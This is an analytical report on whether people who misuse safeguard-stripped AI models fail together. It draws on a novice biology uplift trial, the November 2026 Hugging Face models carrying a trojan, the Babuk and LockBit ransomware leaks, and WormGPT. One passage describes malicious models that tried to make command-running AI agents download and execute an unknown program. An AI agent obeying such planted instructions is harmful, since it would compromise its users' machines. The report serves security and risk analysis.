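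If the two groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with AI and five without, a difference too small to show that AI made anyone worse. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. Righetti's scenario requires an improvement of 10 points among people with a science or engineering degree. If the tasks and participants are comparable, the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not reached that threshold. It is weaker evidence against a large relative improvement, because its results are also compatible with AI nearly tripling a low success rate.

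The result supports the objection for that generation of models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* notes that leading models already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Yet more than nine in ten novices failed, whether or not they used the models. Either the novices lacked hands-on skill, or they didn't get the useful answers out of the models.

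Misuse attempts might still not be independent. Completing the core sequence is only part of an attack, and the few novices who managed it might all rely on the same model for something they could not find elsewhere. They would then succeed or fail together, as in the earlier example of skilled users.

Skill may also come to depend less on the individual. Righetti imagines an AI "lab coach" that watches a user through a camera, corrects mistakes as they happen and sets practice exercises. If a future open-weight model could do this well, its release could raise the skill of many novices at once, and its teaching would be a common cause of their improvement. The trial didn't test models from 2026, so it can't show whether they are any closer to this.

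It would be harder for a model to make people more patient. In a survey Righetti used, experts and forecasters thought only about 15 percent of people who intend to commit bioterrorism would keep working at it for six months, and about 5 percent for a year. A better model could save time, so that more people finish before they give up, but people would still vary in how long they persist.

There may also be a limit that neither skill nor a better model removes. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a new agent would really spread is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. The answer depends mostly on the world outside the laboratory, so he thinks AI can't calculate it and only well-resourced organizations could do the necessary testing. This fits Sandberg and Nelson's result that the hardest step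 largely decides who can succeed.

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed disagreed that any single technical step would block every attempt. They described several imperfect barriers, so weakening two of them can raise the risk by more than the sum of the separate effects. Montague's argument concerns only new agents, and he expects defenders to cope much better with known ones.

Montague's view implies that low-resourced attackers would fail together whichever model they used, and that the next open-weight release would barely change their chances. If Righetti's experts are right, however, a release that weakens several barriers at once could raise all these attackers' chances on the same day, even after years without a success.

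## Malware and reused ransomware code: when a shared tool fails its users

In November 2026 a security researcher found malware in five "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. People who download a model without safeguards usually get it from a stranger, so they rely on that stranger's honesty as well as on the information the model provides. A malicious or flawed file can harm many users at once or make all their attempts fail.

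There is no good public record of unrelated people attacking others with the same AI model without safeguards and then failing together. Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, has a longer record. Criminals have built on two large leaks of ransomware tools since 2021, and security companies have measured some of the results.

### Five malicious models

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. It also describes five malicious models, two published by an account called Mir2k and three by one called timdedid. Mir2k had labelled one of its models as a huihui-ai version of Qwen3.5-9B. Other accounts often repackage huihui-ai's models, so the name would have looked normal, and it is not evidence that huihui-ai was involved.

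*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) give further dates.

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid uploads three models |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models that contain a trojan but no trigger for it |
| 26 | Mir2k adds the trigger to both models, and Düzgün scans the site |
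| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings, with downloads at 2,428 |
| 28 | Downloads reach 2,807, and Hugging Face has disabled all five models |
| 29 | Ollama still offers a copy of one timdedid model, with 173 downloads |

A trojan is malware hidden in something that looks useful. Mir2k's trojan did nothing until the user ran a command that the altered model displayed in its replies. It could then steal passwords saved in the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, though not those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targeted two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, recorded what the user typed and copied, and monitored the screen and webcam. When the computer was idle, it mined cryptocurrency.

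timdedid's models targeted AI agents instead. They tried to make any agent that could run commands download and run another program. Düzgün could not recover that program, so its effects are unknown.

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's headline is a count of Hugging Face downloads, not people, as the article explains. KIberblick notes that nobody knows how many computers the malware infected. The number is probably far below 2,400, because loading a Mir2k model was not enough to start the trojan. People who downloaded a model before 26 November had the trojan on their computers but not the trigger needed to start it.

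### Lawful users were exposed too

Many people run models on their own computers for privacy, as 黃 points out in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. timdedid aimed its models at security users, some of whom presumably defend other people's systems. The malware was as dangerous to them as to criminals, so it isn't a useful deterrent to misuse.

All five malicious models were advertised as free of safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism counted 29,000 such models on Hugging Face, only about 1 percent of its repositories. This suggests that models without safeguards are more likely to contain malware. But only two accounts uploaded the five models, so they are closer to two independent cases than to five.

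Attackers can also hide malware in models that look official. In an earlier case, in May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported malware in a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but also a suspicion that someone had inflated the number. Investigators then found similar malware in six more repositories, only one of which had "uncensored" in its name.

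Models stripped of safeguards are still convenient for people who spread malware. They often don't come from the original developer, so there may be no official copy to compare them with. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, so it is little help with large models.

### Would the malware have stopped misusers?

Mir2k's models otherwise worked normally, so someone could have lost their passwords to the trojan and still used the model to write scam messages. If all thousand people in the running example used an infected copy, and 5 percent of them ran the command and then gave up, the expected number of successes would fall from 1 to 0.95, but the chance of at least one would stay at about 10 percent. Everyone would have the same malicious file, but whether it harmed them would depend partly on their own caution.

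When the concern is a rare catastrophe, a fault that disables the tool for everyone helps defenders much more than separate failures that stop the same number of people on average. Suppose the shared file has a 50 percent chance of becoming useless to all thousand people before any of them succeeds. The expected number of successes falls to 0.5, and the chance of at least one falls to 5 percent. If each person instead had a separate 50 percent chance of losing access, the chance of at least one would fall only to 9.9 percent, as in the earlier example of takedowns that halved the number of attempts.

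The trojan was in particular copies, not in the models themselves. Someone who downloaded the same stripped model from an honest repackager would have had the same capability limit but no trojan. Düzgün also released a free tool that a misuser could use to rebuild an infected file without the malware, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

One person's scan led Hugging Face to disable all five models within about two days. But a copy remained on Ollama, as has happened with other takedowns. KIberblick confirmed that it was identical to one of the malicious files.

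### Two ransomware leaks

In September 2021 someone published the source code of Babuk, a ransomware program, on a Russian-language forum, so other criminals could adapt a working program instead of writing their own. SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, later looked for Babuk code in ransomware for VMware ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one machine. It traced ten ransomware families to the leak, all of which had emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023 (*Hypervisor Ransomware*, 2023).

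SentinelLabs argues that the Babuk leak helped attackers who might not have had the skill to write ransomware for these systems themselves. This is plausible, but the ten families do not represent ten new attackers, since some belonged to groups that were already active and might have used other code without Babuk. The count also does not show how many organizations they attacked.

The second leak, in September 2022, was of the builder for LockBit 3.0, a program that produces finished ransomware from a list of settings. It required even less work because its users didn't need to understand the source code, just as people who download a stripped model don't need to know how to remove refusals.

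In *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* (2023), the security company Kaspersky examined 396 different LockBit samples and found that 312 of them, or 79 percent, came from leaked builders. In 77 samples, the ransom note didn't mention LockBit. Kaspersky took such changes as a sign that people outside the original gang were probably using the builder. It also described an attack by a previously unknown group that called itself the National Hazard Agency.

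The number of samples doesn't measure the number of attacks, because one person can produce dozens of samples with a builder and use none of them, while another can use a single sample against several victims. Kaspersky also looked only at LockBit samples, so 79 percent is the builder's share of those samples, not of all ransomware. The count is good evidence that people used the leaked builder widely, but it doesn't establish how much additional harm the builder caused.

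Kaspersky found that many samples kept the builder's default settings, with only minor changes in some. Unrelated attackers therefore made programs that closely resembled each other. This similarity can help defenders, because a method that detects one sample may detect many others, but it also makes it harder to tell who carried out an attack. SentinelLabs noticed the same problem with Babuk, where shared code no longer shows that two attacks came from the same group.

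### One key for many victims

Ransomware encrypts files so that only someone with the right private key, a secret number, can restore them. Victims who get the key from investigators don't have to pay the attacker for it.

In January 2024 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, announced that it had the decryption key for Tortilla, a variant of the Babuk ransomware. Dutch police had used information from Talos to arrest the person behind Tortilla, and during the operation Talos obtained the attacker's decryption program and extracted the key from it. *New decryptor for Babuk Tortilla ransomware variant released* (2024) explains that the attacker had used the same key for every victim. The security company Avast added the key to a free tool it had released for Babuk victims in 2021, so the tool could now help everyone whose files Tortilla had locked.

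These many attacks came from one operation, and they shared a weakness because the attacker chose to reuse a key, not because of the leak. The key did not unlock files encrypted by unrelated groups that had started from the same Babuk code, unless they used the same key.

The leaked LockBit builder generates a new pair of keys each time someone builds the ransomware, so strangers who use it share the program but not a key. In June 2024, after police had seized the gang's servers, the FBI said it had more than 7,000 LockBit keys. Those keys could help the gang's own victims, but presumably not the victims of outsiders who had generated their own keys with the builder.

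Suppose a hundred attackers use the same leaked program, and each locks ten victims' files with a single key. Recovering one attacker's key would help ten victims, while finding a flaw in the shared encryption code could help all 1,000. Tortilla shows that recovering one key can undo many attacks, but none of the three cases shows a flaw in leaked code undoing attacks by many unrelated people.

The ransomware record therefore provides strong evidence that strangers adopt leaked tools and that their versions resemble each other, and reasonable evidence that some of these people are new to the field. It provides weaker evidence that one discovery will undo the attacks of people who share only the tool.

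### How language models differ from ransomware

Copies of the same ransomware encrypt files in the same way, so a flaw in the encryption could affect every victim. But two people who ask the same model without safeguards the same question can get different answers, so a weakness may affect only one of them. If a model made a fatal error in 90 percent of its answers, independently each time, about 100 of 1,000 users who each asked once would still get an answer without the error.

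The difference is smaller when a model's errors are consistent, as gpt-oss's errors in biology seemed to be, or when the model lacks a necessary fact. The comparison with ransomware therefore fits gaps in knowledge better than occasional bad answers.

Users can also change models. After the original WormGPT closed, criminals could subscribe to a successor, WormGPT 4, for $50 a month or use a free alternative, KawaiiGPT, according to TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware*. In the example above, the shared file had a 50 percent chance of becoming useless. If that happened and everyone could switch to an unrelated model with its own 10 percent chance of being adequate, the overall chance of at least one success would return from 5 to 10 percent.

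Ransomware users can switch programs, but usually not during an attack. Someone planning a crime with a language model, by contrast, can ask several models the same question in one afternoon and compare the answers.

Ransomware and text models differ most in what defenders can do after an attack. A decryption key can restore files months later, but it doesn't recover stolen data, lost working time or a ransom already paid. Misuse of a text model usually leaves nothing to decrypt. If defenders discover that a stripped model writes recognizable scam messages, they may be able to block later ones, but people who have already sent money won't get it back.

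A shared weakness in a text model therefore protects people mainly if it makes the attack fail from the start. Defenders may never learn of the weakness, because failed attempts with a private model may not leave evidence that researchers can collect and compare, as they do with ransomware samples.

Better records exist for open-weight models in general. Ding and Anderson report CrowdStrike's statement that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. But Ding and Anderson don't say that the model's safeguards had been removed, and the number of countries doesn't show whether the attacks shared a weakness.

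The comparison is closest when a language model writes the ransomware. TechRadar reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used WormGPT 4 to build a working program for encrypting files. If many people asked one model for such a program and it tended to make the same encryption mistake, discovering that mistake once could help the victims of unconnected attackers recover their files. Attackers who learned of the mistake could correct it or ask another model, but files they had already locked would remain recoverable.
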